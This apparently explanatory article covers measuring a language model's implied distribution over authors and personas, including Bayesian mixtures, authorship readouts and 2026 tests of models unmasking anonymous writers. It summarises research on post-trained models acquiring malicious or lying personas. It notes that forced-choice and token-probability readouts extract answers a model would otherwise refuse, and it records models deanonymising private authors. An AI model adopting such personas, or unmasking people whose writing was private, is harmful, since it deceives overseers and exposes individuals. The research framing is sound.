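# Measuring a Language Model's Implicit Distribution over Speakers and Characters

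## What it means for a model to hold a distribution over speakers

A language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), called the context, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To generate a continuation, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the context, and repeats the process. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as answering which tokens are likely to come next, assuming that the sequence comes from the same source as the public text of the internet.

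People wrote most of that text, and what comes next depends on who is writing. A sailor and a roofer would continue "We were up on the" differently. To predict well, a model therefore has to use any evidence in the context about who the writer is. That evidence often leaves several writers possible. Measuring a model's implicit distribution over speakers means estimating how much weight its predictions give to each possible writer.

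Such a speaker, author or character is usually called a persona. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* lists finding a good mathematical framing of the term as an open problem, and a commenter on that list would count "wikipedia article" as a persona. A minimal definition is enough for measurement. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) defines a persona by its distribution over statements, meaning how likely the persona is to make each statement. This definition leaves out inner life and can be used in calculations.

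Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network only to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train it further on dialogues, rewarding helpful and accurate replies, which produces a post-trained model. The post-trained model answers by default as one character, an AI helper called the Assistant. A base model can also play the Assistant if its context looks like a transcript of a conversation with a helpful machine, but it will continue a recipe or a quarrel just as readily.

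### Where the idea came from

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the agent likely to have produced the context, and that these inferences then shape what it generates. The paper illustrates this with an invented encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network (an older design than today's transformers) on them, with no label for who wrote what.

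Of the articles that the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an author who believes everything, close to the equal thirds in the training data. A linear classifier identified the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. Each article is consistent with one author's views, but different articles contradict each other, so it would be a mistake to ask what the network as a whole believes about the toy world.

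A human writer has beliefs before writing, but this network starts an article with no particular author fixed. Information about the author enters the context gradually, as the network samples text.

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus described this idea in different terms, calling the model a simulator and the characters in its output simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues adopted these terms. They write that a dialogue agent "generates a distribution of characters, and refines that distribution as the dialogue progresses", rather than settling on one role in advance. They call this distribution a superposition of simulacra, and take no position on whether the network represents the characters internally.

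### The mixture formula

The encyclopedia is an example of a mixture: a distribution over text formed by averaging the distributions of several personas, each with a weight. Write x for the context, y for what comes next, and c for a persona in the candidate set, the list of personas under consideration. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x).$$

The term p(y|x,c) is the probability that persona c, having written x, goes on to write y. The term p(c|x) is the weight on that persona after the context has been taken into account, its posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

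$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, p(c)}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\, p(c')}.$$

Here p(c) is the prior, the weight on the persona before any text, and p(x|c) is the likelihood, the probability that this persona would have written exactly the text in the context. The likelihood of a long passage is tiny, so calculations use its logarithm. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

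Choi and Li (2024) wrote the formula in this form for personas in *PICLe*, building on Xie and colleagues' 2021 account of in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They used it to choose three example statements to place in the context, so that a model would answer yes/no questions as a given persona would. They picked the statements whose likelihood under the persona, p(x|c), most exceeded their likelihood under the ordinary model. Averaged over 99 personas, a chat version of Llama 2 gave the persona's answer 88.1% of the time, against 65.5% with no examples. Three random examples already reached 79.7%, so the Bayesian selection rule accounted for about eight points of the improvement. Choi and Li had to train a separate copy of the model on each persona's statements to obtain p(x|c), because the original model has no output that gives it.

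The formula describes a model's behaviour without specifying the mechanism that produces it. *R$^2$A* (2026) splits generation into "persona selection", p(c|x), and "persona realization", p(y|x,c), and states explicitly that a network need not implement the two as separate modules. Two sampling procedures also give the same distribution over continuations. One draws a persona once from the posterior and uses it to generate the whole continuation. The other averages over all the personas at every token and updates their weights after each token drawn. A reader therefore couldn't tell from the output which procedure had been used, however many samples there were.

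### A diary with three possible authors

Suppose that the context is a passage from an anonymous diary, and that the candidates are a sailor, a teacher and a teenager. Their priors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The log-likelihoods of the passage are −100, −102 and −104 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Only differences between these numbers matter, so one may add 100 to each. The weights are then proportional to

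- sailor: 0.2 × e⁰ = 0.200
- teacher: 0.5 × e⁻² ≈ 0.068
- teenager: 0.3 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.005

and dividing by their sum, 0.273, gives posteriors of about 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. A small advantage per token has overturned the prior. If the passage is fifty tokens long, the sailor's lead over the teacher comes to 0.04 nats a token, which nobody would notice by reading.

The same calculation is often easier to follow as odds. The log of the posterior odds equals the log of the prior odds plus the difference in log-likelihood. For sailor against teacher, that is ln(0.2/0.5) + 2 ≈ 1.08, or odds of nearly three to one. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) built a model of persona-matching behaviour on this equation. They put growing numbers of example answers from a persona into the context of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct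 and also pushed its activations, the vectors of numbers inside the network, towards the persona. Their equation treats the examples as evidence and the push as a change of prior, and its predictions of held-out answer probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual values. They fitted a discounted version of Bayes' rule, in which the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. Under the plain rule, twice as many equally informative examples should contribute twice the evidence.

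Back to the diary. Say that the sailor would write "deck" as the next word with probability 0.10, and the teacher and the teenager with probability 0.01 each. The mixture gives "deck" a probability of

$$0.73 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.01 \approx 0.076.$$

If the model samples "deck", that word joins the context and counts as further evidence, so the sailor's weight rises from 0.73 to about 0.96. If it samples any other word, the weight falls to about 0.71. This is the gradual commitment that Andreas described. Two continuations of the same diary can drift towards different authors only because their first few words differed.

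Two measures are useful for comparing sets of weights. The total variation distance between distributions p and q is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |p(c) - q(c)|,$$

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Between the prior and the posterior of the diary it is about 0.53. It also serves to grade a readout, meaning any procedure that turns a model and a text into estimated weights. A readout that ignored the priors and used the likelihoods alone would return 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, at a distance of 0.13 from the correct posterior. It would still name the right favourite.

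Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\ln p(c).$$

The entropy over authors is 0 when one candidate has all the weight, and for three candidates it cannot exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats. The passage lowers the diary's entropy from 1.03 nats to 0.65. This entropy is different from the entropy over next words. Even if the sailor were certainly the author, "deck" would have a probability of only 0.10. Continuations from one known author still vary, so variety among samples is not by itself a sign of several authors.

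### Why one next-word distribution cannot reveal the weights

Someone who sees only the output, a probability of 0.076 for "deck", can't recover the weights from it, because different weights can produce the same probability. The posterior of 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02 gives 0.076, but so do weights of 0.73, 0 and 0.27, because the teacher and the teenager use the word equally often. A single author who writes "deck" at such points 7.6% of the time would also give the same probability.

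Looking at the whole vocabulary helps only if one knows each candidate's own next-word distribution. One can then find the weights by solving a set of linear equations, provided that none of these distributions is a combination of the others. But the model supplies only the average. Any distribution over tokens could belong to one persona, or be the average of two personas whose word preferences differ from it in opposite directions, or even the average of thousands of personas who each always write the same word.

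Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2008) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the study of identifiability assumes the distribution of the observations is known exactly, and asks whether the hidden quantities can in principle be determined from it. If they can't, more data won't help. Drawing a million next words from the diary would pin down the 0.076 to several decimal places but tell us nothing more about the authors.

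The remedy is to have several observations that share one hidden source. Allman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the weights and component distributions can be recovered for almost all parameter values if the number of sources is known and there are at least three observations that are independent of one another once the source is fixed. With two sources and only two observations, a two-parameter continuum of solutions generally fits equally well, according to the survey of results in *Identifying Finite Mixtures of Nonparametric Product Distributions and Causal Inference of Confounders* (2013). Having at least three observations is not always enough, however. Allman and colleagues cite a case with three hidden classes and four yes/no observations, which has 14 unknowns, but the distributions it can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many settings give the same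 data.

Text fits these theorems badly because successive words by one author depend on each other through grammar and subject matter, and because nobody knows how many personas to allow for. The theorems also recover classes without names, so they might establish that some source has weight 0.73, but not that it is a sailor. They are still useful because they show that the evidence about a mixture's weights lies in how the parts of a single continuation occur together. Separate continuations of one context each in effect draw a new author, whereas the sentences within one long continuation share an author, so a collection of one-word samples contains none of this evidence.

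### Who wrote, who writes next, and who the model says is writing

The phrase "the model's distribution over speakers" can refer to three sets of weights. The authorship weights concern who wrote the text so far. The next-speaker weights concern whose voice the continuation will be in. The stated weights are those the model gives when asked who is writing.

In an ideal mixture of single-author texts, authorship weights and next-speaker weights are equal, because whoever wrote the first half of a text, such as an encyclopedia article, also writes the second half. The c that Bayes' rule infers from the context is the same c whose habits govern the next word, so p(c|x) gives both sets of weights.

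A chat breaks this link. Suppose that a user pastes the diary passage into a message to a post-trained model. The authorship weights for the passage can remain 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, but the reply will come from the Assistant with probability close to 1. One now needs two variables, a for the author of the passage and s for the speaker of the reply:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a}\sum_{s} p(y \mid x, a, s)\, p(a, s \mid x).$$

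The author can still influence the reply, since the Assistant may ask which ship it was. But none of the replies would be in the sailor's voice, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that the model had given the sailor no weight. The effect does not depend on post-training, because a base model continuing a play also has to write the next line for whichever character speaks next, regardless of who spoke last.

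Stated weights can differ from either of the other two. An answer to "Who wrote this?" is a continuation, so its probability depends on what tends to follow such a question in the voice of whoever is answering. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tests whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, under various personas, claims to have written a given text. It reports that the model processes memorised text with very low entropy, meaning it is nearly certain of each next word, yet readily denies having written it. For these texts, inferring the model's claims of authorship from ease of prediction would give the wrong answer.

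Fiction complicates this further because a story has an author as well as characters. Andreas gives a model a scene in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt describes Pat as a physicist, the model writes that Pat predicts they will fall at the same rate. When the prompt says Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model writes that Pat predicts the ball will land first, and the narration adds that this is incorrect. The narrator therefore knows something the character does not. The diary could likewise come from a novelist who has invented a sailor. "Sailor" would then be right about the character but wrong about the author, and the difference affects what text is likely to follow. A novelist may end the diary and start a chapter in another voice, which a sailor keeping a diary is unlikely to do. If a candidate set mixes authors with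 characters, there is no single right answer to measure.

### The persona selection model

The most developed statement of the view for present-day chatbots is *The Persona Selection Model* (February 2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They credit the underlying idea to Andreas, janus and Shanahan, among others, and add an account of post-training.

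*The persona selection model* holds that pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, including hypotheses that the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then updates this distribution, with each training example adding weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response and reducing the weight of the others. The result is a posterior over Assistant personas, which the context of a particular conversation narrows further. The traits of the resulting Assistant are a key determinant of how the chatbot behaves. The Assistant is therefore a distribution, and the paper does not claim that it is one coherent character across all contexts.

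This is Bayes' rule with training examples in place of diary entries, and it accounts for some odd findings. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests later express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code unasked is more likely to be malicious than someone who does not, so the training favours the hypothesis that the speaker is malicious. The broad change does not appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. A helpful programmer would also comply with such a request, so the examples are about equally likely under the malicious and helpful hypotheses, and the odds barely change.

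Evidence from inside the networks is consistent with this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took early checkpoints of a base model, extracted directions in activation space that correspond to character traits, and found that these directions still steer the post-trained model. This supports the claim that post-training draws on personas already present in the base model, but it does not establish that the model weighs them by Bayes' rule.

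Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the "operating system" view, in which the network is a neutral engine and all goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it runs. At the other is the "shoggoth", an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. Between these is the "router", a learned mechanism that chooses among personas to serve a goal that none of them has. Their example is a model that has learned two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it may learn to play an Alice who lies, or it may switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The identifiability problem matters in practice here because the denials could be identical in both cases, but only the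 first involves a dishonest persona.

Marks and colleagues also report a result that is hard to reconcile with a pure mixture of speakers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that announced a coin flip and broke off just before the outcome. The user would give the model a harmless probability exercise if the coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas its base model typically gave each side about 50% over many variants of the test. A user reporting a fair coin flip has no reason to favour heads, yet the model's continuation of the user's message followed the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits gain weight in everything the model writes, whoever is supposed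 to be speaking. If this is right, the Assistant's traits in a post-trained model influence even p(y|x,c), the term that should reflect only the candidate speaker.

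## Asking the model who wrote a text

The most direct way to find out which author a model infers from a text is to show it the text and ask. The answer can be a name, a choice from a list or a set of numbers, all of which give stated weights. The ability to answer well is nicknamed truesight. *Truesight*, a benchmark proposal, defines it as inferring hidden properties of the author and the writing context from the text alone.

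### Forms of the question

An open question ("Who wrote this?") returns one name. The model lists no alternatives and any writer could be a candidate, so there is nothing to normalise. Some testers also ask for a confidence, which gives the weight on that name but not how the rest is divided among other candidates. Repeating the question in fresh sessions and counting the names gives a rough distribution, but a name that the model would give 2% of the time has a two-in-three chance of never appearing in twenty tries.

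A forced choice supplies the candidates. The prompt lists them (A for the sailor, B for the teacher, C for the teenager) and asks for a letter. The tester then reads the label-token probability of each letter, meaning the probability the model gives to that letter as the next token. Other tokens take some of the probability too, so one divides by the total for the letters:

$$q(c) = \frac{p(\ell_c \mid x, \text{question})}{\sum_{c'} p(\ell_{c'} \mid x, \text{question})},$$

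where ℓ_c is the letter for candidate c. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, the readout gives 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. The division conceals that a fifth of the probability went to something that was not an answer, so testers should report that share as well.

The tester can also ask the model to write a percentage for each candidate. These verbalized probabilities are ordinary text, so the tester has to rescale them if they do not add up to 100. The list needs an entry for "someone else", because otherwise the model has to divide the full 100% among names that may all be wrong.

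Because a base model has no Assistant to ask, testers append a template such as "comment by" to the text and read the distribution over the next token. The probabilities sum to 1 over the whole vocabulary, so a name's probability depends on how much goes to other names and to tokens that do not begin a name. If a name can start with several tokens, such as capitalised and lowercase forms, testers add their probabilities. If two candidates' names start with the same token, testers multiply in the probabilities of later tokens to tell them apart. The template is also evidence about the author. Text followed by "comment by" is presumably a forum comment, which makes people who write forum comments more likely candidates, so the result is p(c | x, template) and not quite p(c | x).

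### Calibration and the logarithmic score

In the earlier example of the anonymous diary, the correct posterior is 0.73 for the sailor, 0.25 for the teacher and 0.02 for the teenager. If a model states exactly these probabilities and the teacher turns out to be the author, the model has not made a mistake, because the teacher should have written a quarter of such diaries. Judging stated probabilities therefore requires many texts whose authors are known.

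A readout is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that among all the cases in which it gives a candidate 73%, that candidate is the author 73% of the time. A calibrated readout can still be useless for telling the candidates apart. For example, a readout that ignored the passage and always returned the priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated if the three people wrote those shares of the diaries.

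The logarithmic score also rewards being informative. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true author, so the best possible score is 0. For the diary it is ln 0.73 ≈ −0.31 if the sailor wrote it, −1.39 if the teacher did and −3.91 if the teenager did. When the stated weights are correct, the average over many such diaries is

$$0.73 \ln 0.73 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.02 \ln 0.02 \approx -0.65,$$

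which is the entropy of the posterior with a minus sign. Any other answer does worse on average. An overconfident model that said 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 would gain a little whenever the sailor was the author, but its average would fall to −0.77. Accuracy would not register the difference, because both answers name the sailor and both are right 73% of the time.

The score imposes an infinite penalty when the model gives the real author zero probability. Some testers therefore prefer the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth (1 for the real author, 0 for everyone else). With several candidates, it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2.

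### Early tests

A 2024 experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI chat model, used the forced choice on essays that OkCupid users had written for their dating profiles in 2012. The users had also stated their demographic details. The model saw about 300 words and had to choose between kinds of author, by gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity, education (college or not) or age (up to 30, or older). The experimenters treated the five most probable next tokens as the model's distribution. They chose the Brier score because GPT-3.5 sometimes put all its probability on a wrong answer.

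The model did much better than a baseline that always returned the population shares on gender, education and ethnicity, but no better on sexual orientation or age. It got gender right 86% of the time, and 80% on a set of student essays too recent to have been in its training data. One commenter suggested that the failure on age may come from the model's prior, because it had learned from writers of all ages, whereas dating-site users are mostly young. Recalibrating the model's probabilities afterwards, by fitting a rising curve that maps them to observed frequencies, improved the Brier score on three of the five attributes but did not improve accuracy.

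In an earlier, informal test, the tester prompted GPT-4's base model to name individual authors. The tester appended "comment by" to comments from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and read the model's next-token probabilities. After a comment by Gwern, one of the forum's most prolific writers, about 92% of the probability was on tokens that begin that name. After a comment by Beth Barnes on the same page, about 6% was on Barnes's name.

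The 6% looks like a failure, but it was some 1,100 times the probability that Barnes's name received after Gwern's comment. Comparing the same name after two different texts, x₁ and x₂, is a useful trick, because by Bayes' rule

$$\frac{p(c \mid x_1)}{p(c \mid x_2)} = \frac{p(x_1 \mid c)/p(x_1)}{p(x_2 \mid c)/p(x_2)},$$

and the prior p(c) has cancelled. How famous the candidate is no longer matters. The same ratio for Gwern was only about 35, since the model was fairly ready to name Gwern after either comment. By this measure the evidence in the text was stronger for Barnes, the author with 6%, than for Gwern, the author with 92%. In davinci-002, a weaker base model with the same training cutoff, the ratios were about four for both. The probabilities themselves were tiny, but they had moved in the right direction.

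### Unpublished texts in 2026

Interest revived in April 2026, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from her writing. The model named her after she pasted in 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, both well-known bloggers. Claude also named Piper from a school progress report, about 500 words of an unpublished fantasy novel, and a college application essay she had written fifteen years earlier. Piper got the same result for the column through the API, as did a friend on another computer, so the model is unlikely to have taken her name from her account.

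Megan McArdle, in a column quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), found that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify the author, but as few as 124 of a eulogy. Tom Chivers replicated the finding with part of a 2019 book, according to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), although a published book is weaker evidence because it may be in the model's training data. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, also reported success, despite being "one of the most minor Internet personalities".

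Stevens's test shows how fragile such results can be. The sample was two paragraphs involving Brazilian jiu-jitsu, a subject on which Stevens had published almost nothing. In an update to *claude knows who you are*, the copy of the post on LessWrong, Stevens wrote that the test had worked at least 90% of the time on one day and about 15% of the time on the next, for no known reason. Some readers replicated the result with their own writing, but others could not. One reader suspected a selection effect, in which the few people who succeed are the ones who write about it. The x in p(c|x) is also everything in the context, including what the software adds, so information the user did not mean to include can affect the answer. For example, a user's standing instructions carry over into Claude's incognito mode, and one reader of Piper's article at first kept getting names from a list of favourite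 writers in their settings.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) reported a systematic test in November in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave five newer models single texts with an open question and no tools, web access or list of candidates. The largest set held 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. A random guess from the full list of reviewers would be right about once in three thousand tries. On recent Reddit comments, where the answer is a username, Fable 5.2 scored 31% and Opus 5.5 scored 17%.

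This rules out the selection effect and largely rules out memorisation, but it doesn't show how much of the recognition depends on style. For each of 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords and asked it for two researchers who work on the problem. It named an author in 12% of cases. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it read the full text and had to name the author. Much of what identifies a scientist is evidently the subject, which is good evidence of authorship but won't help distinguish a sailor from a teacher when both write about the weather.

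Stated confidence was informative but not calibrated. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 stated an average confidence of 17% and was right 27% of the time. When it stated 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. Only 0.3% of its answers were both wrong and given with a confidence of 80% or more, compared with 5.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the least accurate of the five models on the ICML reviews and had the highest average confidence. A stated confidence of 25% therefore corresponds to quite different accuracy in different models, so a tester who wants probabilities has to recalibrate each model on texts with known authors.

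Desai and colleagues also asked Fable 5.2 the Reddit question five times. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but only a third of the comments received the same name every time. It was right in all five runs for 25% of comments and wrong in all five for 63%. Most changes were from one wrong name to another. If the five answers are treated as draws from a distribution over authors, that distribution would be concentrated on one name for users the model can identify and spread over many wrong names for the rest. A sensible posterior would look roughly like this, except that for the rest it would put much of its weight on "unknown author".

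### Refusals and crowding by famous names

A refusal carries no information about the author. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of 1,258 Reddit comments through the programming interface, but for 323 of them through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The model is unlikely to have been less able to infer the author's traits in Claude Code, so the difference must come mostly from refusals. Piper also needed a more insistent prompt to get Claude to identify a student applying to college. *Truesight* recommends a forced choice or label-token probabilities because a model can still favor one answer letter over another when it would refuse to give a written answer.

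Authors the model doesn't know are a harder problem, because pressing it for an answer can't produce a name it never learned. Fable 5.2 identified every story by authors with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, but 4% of those by authors with no profile there. On these grounds, Mills objects in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous* that the alarming demonstrations concern well-known writers. When Piper tried passages from friends who publish little, Claude named other friends of theirs who publish more. One Finnish LessWrong user told another that Claude kept attributing the first user's texts to the second. Claude had apparently narrowed the author down to a small group and then named its best-known member.

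Accuracy figures can hide this crowding. Desai and colleagues also had models guess which company's AI had written a text, using 2,542 texts from 11 companies. Fable 5.2 recognised 99% of the texts by Anthropic's models, but it also attributed to Anthropic nearly all the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. When it named Anthropic, it was right only 51% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol named OpenAI for 1,808 of the texts and was right about 14% of those. Desai and colleagues think the Chinese models may write like Claude because their makers trained them on its output, so some of the wrong answers may reflect a correct identification of the style. Either way, a tester needs to know both how often the model recognises a candidate's texts and how often it is right when it names that candidate.

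The wording of the question can also exclude the true answer. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 770 of 1,559 public peer reviews as AI-generated. The prompt asked for a human author, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the flagged reviews. A simple precaution against naming people unfamiliar to the model is to ask it to rate its familiarity with each name, without showing it any text. Desai and colleagues did this on a scale from 0 to 3. For the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 identified none of the texts by reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those by reviewers it rated 3. A forced choice between a candidate rated 3 and one rated 0 is likely to measure fame as much as authorship.

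### Option order and the first token

A forced choice avoids refusals but has other problems, such as answers that can depend on the order of the options. *Truesight* lists this order among the things a benchmark should vary. Suppose a model doubles the odds of whichever option comes first. With the sailor first, the diary's weights of 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02 become 0.84, 0.14 and 0.01. With the teacher first, they become 0.58, 0.40 and 0.02. The sailor has the largest weight in both cases, but the teacher's weight is nearly three times as large when the teacher is listed first as when the sailor is.

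If position multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, as here, a researcher can correct for it exactly by rotating the list so that each candidate appears once in each place, averaging the logarithms of each candidate's probabilities over the rotations, and normalising again. Every candidate then receives the same total bonus from position, so the bonus cancels. If the model's preference for the first place depends on which candidate is in it, this correction is not enough, but varying the order at least reveals the problem.

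The first-token probabilities can also disagree with the answer the model would go on to write. A chat model may put most of its probability on openings such as "I" or "Based", leaving half a percent for all the answer letters together. Dividing each letter's probability by that half percent gives a distribution that sums to one, but the model would almost never answer with a letter alone. If it could first write "Based on the nautical vocabulary", it might give a different letter.

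For models that reason before they answer, the mismatch is larger. Write r for the reasoning. The distribution over final answers is

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, r),$$

and the letter that follows one particular r will usually have a probability near 1, because the reasoning has already settled on it. One such number is no measure of uncertainty. A tester has to sample many chains of reasoning and average, or else suppress the reasoning and measure something different. How different can be seen from the Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as a little familiar. It named 8% of them at low reasoning effort and 38% at the maximum.

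### Rounding and probability words

People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, and models that learned from them may do the same. A model that rounds the diary's posterior to the nearest five percent outputs 75%, 25% and 0%, with the 0% assigned to the teenager. These values are close to the exact posterior, but their average logarithmic score is minus infinity because the teenager writes one such diary in fifty. The usual fix is to mix in a little of the uniform distribution. Keeping 97% of the rounded probabilities and sharing the other 3% equally gives the teenager 1% and an average score of −0.66, almost as good as the exact posterior's.

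A separate question is whether a model's numbers have a stable meaning. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* with 19 models, the newest of which, GPT-5.5, is somewhat behind current models. They gave each model a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or phrase expressing that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for the number.

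GPT-5.5's answers differed from the starting number by 4.5 points on average, Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, which is the average error of a model that ignores its input and always answers 50. Part of the error comes from using only a limited set of numbers. If a model uses k evenly spaced values, its average error is at least 25/k, because each value covers a range 100/k wide and numbers in that range are on average a quarter of its width from the middle. GPT-5.4 used nine values, so 2.8 of its 5.0 points of error were unavoidable.

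An error of five percentage points matters little for a sailor at 73%, but it exceeds the whole probability for a teenager at 2%. Any readout covering dozens of unlikely candidates will mostly involve probabilities this small. Verbal answers such as "possibly a teacher" are riskier than numbers and should not be used in calculations. Petridis and colleagues found that models rated "possible" at about 51 on average, compared with about 37 for people, and that they also rated "unlikely" higher than people do.

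Petridis and colleagues cite a review which found that token probabilities are a more reliable guide to a model's confidence than what it writes, and that written confidence tends to be too high. On authorship, Fable 5.2's written confidence is too low. In Petridis and colleagues' experiment, when the open model GPT-OSS-20B was asked to explain its rating of "almost certain", it sometimes estimated how likely the wording of the prompt was to occur in ordinary text, and answered one percent. Without the explanation, nobody would have known that the model had answered a different question.

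### Whose opinion the answer is

A more basic objection applies even to a model that is calibrated, never refuses and is unaffected by the order of options. A post-trained model asked who wrote a text gives the Assistant's opinion, shaped by the Assistant's manners and its beliefs about what it can do. Stevens found that Claude often firmly believed it could not do the task it then performed. The network need not use the Assistant's opinion of the author when it continues the diary.

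A model's stated reasons for naming an author don't establish how it chose the name. To explain why it had named Piper, Claude told her that effective altruists famously love a film she had reviewed. She doubts that they do, and concluded that Claude makes up its explanations afterwards. Desai and colleagues had another model check 5,414 factual claims from similar explanations against web searches, which supported 96% of them. But a model could produce a true statement about Piper just as easily after choosing her name as before.

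Despite this objection, the answer can still be scored. If the Assistant names one reviewer in thousands from an unpublished text, the network has extracted information about the author from that text. The logarithmic score gives a lower bound on the amount of information. The entropy of the diary's prior is 1.03 nats. If a model's answers over many diaries had an average score of −0.65, they would carry at least 1.03 − 0.65 = 0.38 nats of information about the author per diary, whichever character gave the answers.

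I think this reply rebuts the objection that the answers are mere talk, but it does not show that they measure the weights behind the continuations.

The score measures whether the answer is correct, but the aim is to learn whether it matches the model's state. An answer can reflect more knowledge of the author than the model would use to continue the text. Long reasoning raises Fable 5.2's score from 8% to 38%, but the model does that reasoning only because it was asked, and would not do it in a plain continuation of the same comment.

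Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the names of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in the style of each, then asked it in a separate query who had written them. Among the accounts it rated as familiar, the model recognised at least one imitation for 45% of those it had identified from real comments and 4% of those it had failed to identify. The ability to imitate a user recognisably thus went together with the ability to identify that user from real comments, and knowing the name alone was not enough.

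We would expect that if both abilities drew on the same stored knowledge of how a person writes. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so it could have put in the clichés it later looked for. It also had the username in its context as it wrote. In the diary case, the context contains no name, and the model would have to weigh the sailor against the teacher without being asked to.

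## Asking questions that the model answers as the speaker

A tester can also interview the speaker without asking who it is. For the diary, the context would contain the passage followed by an interviewer's question to the diarist, such as "Have you ever slept on deck?" The tester then reads the probabilities the model gives to Yes and No as the diarist's answer. Provided the format makes clear that the diarist is replying, these probabilities are evidence about the next-speaker weights rather than the Assistant's opinion about who wrote the passage.

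To turn the probability of Yes into a weight, one has to know how the candidates would answer. Write w for the weight on the sailor, u for the probability that the sailor would answer Yes, and v for the probability that anyone else would. Then

$$p(\text{Yes}) = wu + (1-w)v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{p(\text{Yes}) - v}{u - v}.$$

With w = 0.73, u = 0.9 and v = 0.1, the model should answer Yes with probability 0.68. A tester who knows u and v can calculate w from that probability. If everyone answers a question the same way, such as "Do you like Sundays?", then u and v are equal and the answer gives no information about w.

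### Five personas and up to 128 answers

The most thorough use of this method is the study by Bigelow and colleagues, whose belief equation was outlined earlier. They used five sets of 1,000 items, each asking "Is the following statement something you would say?" The personas in three sets express psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), and those in the other two express moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Post-trained models rarely talk like this, so the probability of the persona's answers had plenty of room to rise. The persona answers Yes to half the items and No to the other half, so a model that always gives the same answer matches the persona only half the time.

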